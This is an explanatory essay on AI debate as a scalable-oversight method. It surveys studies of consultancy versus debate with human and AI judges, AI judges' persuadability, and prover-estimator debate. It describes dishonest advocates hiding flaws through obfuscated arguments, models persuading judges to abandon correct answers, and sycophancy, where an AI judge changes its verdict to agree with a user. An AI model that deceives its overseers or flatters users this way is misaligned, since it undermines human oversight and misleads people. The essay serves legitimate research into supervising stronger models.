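A judge who keeps losing arguments to better reasoners could stop changing her mind in response to arguments. Scott Alexander defends this attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained that too few people have the basic skill of accepting a conclusion after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander came to think that learning this skill would be a terrible idea for most people, because a skilled enough arguer could convince them of almost anything.

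Alexander read the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and found them convincing. He then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then Velikovsky's answers to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians also convinced him, even though their theories contradicted each other. He decided to ignore such arguments and trust the professors.

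This is correct if arguments for false claims sound as good as arguments for true ones, since a convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1. But few judges are completely unable to tell them apart. Suppose a judge finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing, and 60% of arguments for false ones. If she hears one randomly chosen argument for a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, she will be right 65% of the time if she follows her reaction, and 50% of the time if she ignores it. If the advocate can try out five arguments and use one that works, however, he will have a convincing one for 99% of false claims and nearly all true ones, so her reaction will be almost no evidence of whether the claim is true.

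The attitude therefore makes most sense towards skilled advocates with many arguments to choose from, on subjects where the judge has a better source to rely on instead. Alexander acknowledges that it also has a social cost. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the ones who discover that something everyone believes is wrong. And a judge who never changes their mind helps an advocate who benefits from inaction. The tobacco industry, for example, didn't need to convince people that smoking was safe if it could persuade them that the question was too confusing to settle.

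### One AI advocate or two

Researchers have tested several of these ideas with AI models as advocates, to learn whether people or weaker models can supervise models that know more than they do. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer. In debate, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposite answers.

In early experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, the questions were about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate could beat consultancy because the debaters quoted parts of the passage that the judge needed. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Gains were also smaller in later tests in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges could see the whole problem.

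An opponent can help a judge who lacks evidence just by revealing what the other side left out, but a judge who reasons poorly needs an opponent who can point to a mistake she is able to recognise.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a test that mixes the two. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. Each judge gave an initial answer, then questioned either one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds. The models could cite relevant sources they had been given. A single copy, acting as a consultant, argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time.

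| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% correct | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The final advantage of debate was about 10 points overall and 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

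A lone consultant was persuasive whichever side it was on. When it told judges they were wrong, 75% of those who were wrong ended up with the right answer, but 51% of those who were right abandoned the right answer. The judges' confidence was also misleading. The average squared gap between how confident they were and whether they were right was 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.231 after debate and 0.25 for someone who always reports 50% confidence.

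The second debater brought both more evidence and challenges to it, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gain. A consultant who is wrong half the time is also an easy baseline to beat. In practice, people usually consult AI models because the models are right more often than that.

### When the judge can already see everything

Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. Their judges saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The model that wrote the solution argued for its own answer instead of an assigned one. In the debate version, a separate critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a computer could check.

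The judges' scores depended on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. In each pairing, the debater was better at the task than the judge.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
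| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate can help a judge who isn't missing any evidence. Where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles by itself, but it could make use of a critic who pointed to a grid that the proposed rule got wrong.

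Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings where debate helped and those where it didn't. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in those pairings worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions were missing in the same two of the five pairings, which are too few to show which condition matters more.

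Longer debates didn't help. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, the successful judges reached the same verdict as they did with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Most of the benefit came from a single independent review.

The critic in this experiment could agree with the solution and had no reward for misleading the judge. In the successful pairings, the judges' accuracy was within three points of the critic's. That is good news if the critic is honest, but the experiment doesn't show how judges would do against a critic that tries to mislead them.

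### Judges who follow the better advocate

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested AI judges with advocates that were trying to win. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

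Each advocate argued randomly assigned sides, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would have found for each of them half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and more than 90% of the time in the most uneven pairings.

A judge should sometimes respond to a better argument, and these cases have no agreed right answer, so the figures don't show how often persuasion led to a mistake. Suttle and Lillis looked for clues in two further tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, judges who had reached a decision without hearing any arguments were shown only an argument against it.

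| Judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Swapping the order changed the verdict | One-sided argument changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in most cases when the arguments came in a different order, and it nearly always accepted a one-sided argument. The win rates alone make it look like the most independent judge, but it seems to have resisted the better advocate because it couldn't identify which one was better. Resisting the better advocate is therefore no proof of good judgement.

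How the argument was presented also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw the opposing argument on its own, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. A judge that hears two parties mostly avoids this pressure, because it has no single user to please.

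Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side, and agreed with each other on only 100 of 180. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges were apparently persuaded partly by features that these two graduates did not count as legal quality.

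### Does help beat simple deference?

If an AI adviser is usually right, a judge can do well by accepting everything it says. An oversight method is useful only if it does better than that, which is harder than beating a consultant who is wrong half the time.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their checking.

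GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants who did their own research were right 74% of the time, and those with the extra guidance 73%. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither group did better than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used GPT-3.5, which was also right 75% of the time. Those who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer 73%.

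GPT-4's guidance was poor. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions would help a non-expert discover the error. If GPT-4 couldn't identify the error itself, it was poorly placed to suggest where to look.

After their research, the participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and several participants said they trusted an answer because they had found nothing against it. But some increase would be reasonable. Suppose a judge's research reveals a problem with 30% of wrong answers and appears to reveal one with 5% of right ones. If she is 75% confident in an answer at first and finds nothing against it, she should become 80% confident. Her confidence will rise for most wrong answers too, because her research usually misses the error. She would be mistaken only if she became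 more confident than that by treating her research as thorough.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent can help a weak judge by showing her the flaw in an argument, but only if the opponent can find it. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate with reasonable effort, even if both advocates know that it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments came up naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

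In their example, a dishonest advocate claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both advocates can quickly test the number and see that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest advocate divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent has to pick a range to challenge, and the dishonest advocate divides that range into ten again. This continues until a range is small enough for the judge to check.

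If the opponent picks a range without a factor, everything the advocate says from then on is true, and the judge sees nothing wrong. If there is one false claim at each step, an opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking it each time, so the chance of exposing the lie after five steps is one in 100,000.

### Making the advocate find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse the burden. In their design, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The advocate, whom they call the prover, then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. The opponent is called the estimator. A debate goes like this:

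1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover earns more if the estimator agrees with the answer.
2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks a smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round.
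5. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's next set of probabilities contradicts the previous one in the direction the prover predicted, and pays a penalty if it goes the other way.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides a claim that is small enough to check, and the prover's reward depends on how far the estimator was from the judge's answer.

Suppose the prover uses the trick with the ranges and exactly one of the ten contains a factor. The estimator can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent with each other. If the prover picks a range and says that 10% is too high, it will be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.9. On average it gains nothing, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

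To win with a true claim, the prover needs a stable argument. Suppose each of the smaller answers has a probability of at most ε of being changed to a wrong one. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to produce a tie, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the claim has at most a 4% chance of failing. In a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10.

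Let d be the number of times the debate breaks a claim into smaller ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

- A prover who can correctly answer every smaller claim in a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to P(the prover's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation.

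A prover therefore gets the most reward by giving true answers and supporting them with stable arguments. Stability also affects how many debates are needed for training. If each claim has ten parts, all true, and the conclusion needs only a majority of them, ρ is 2. With five rounds, it then takes on the order of 2⁵, or 32, debates to get a useful training signal, compared with 10⁵ if an opponent challenges parts at random. For the ten-step proof, ρ is 10, so this advantage disappears.

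An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the method cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake and suggest that future methods might use computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem, caused by how they had defined stability.

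The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires each claim to have only a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is about a billion when q is 10. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator.

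The theorem also assumes that the human judge is right about the small claim at the end. If people consistently make the same mistake about such claims, training will reward a prover for making it too.
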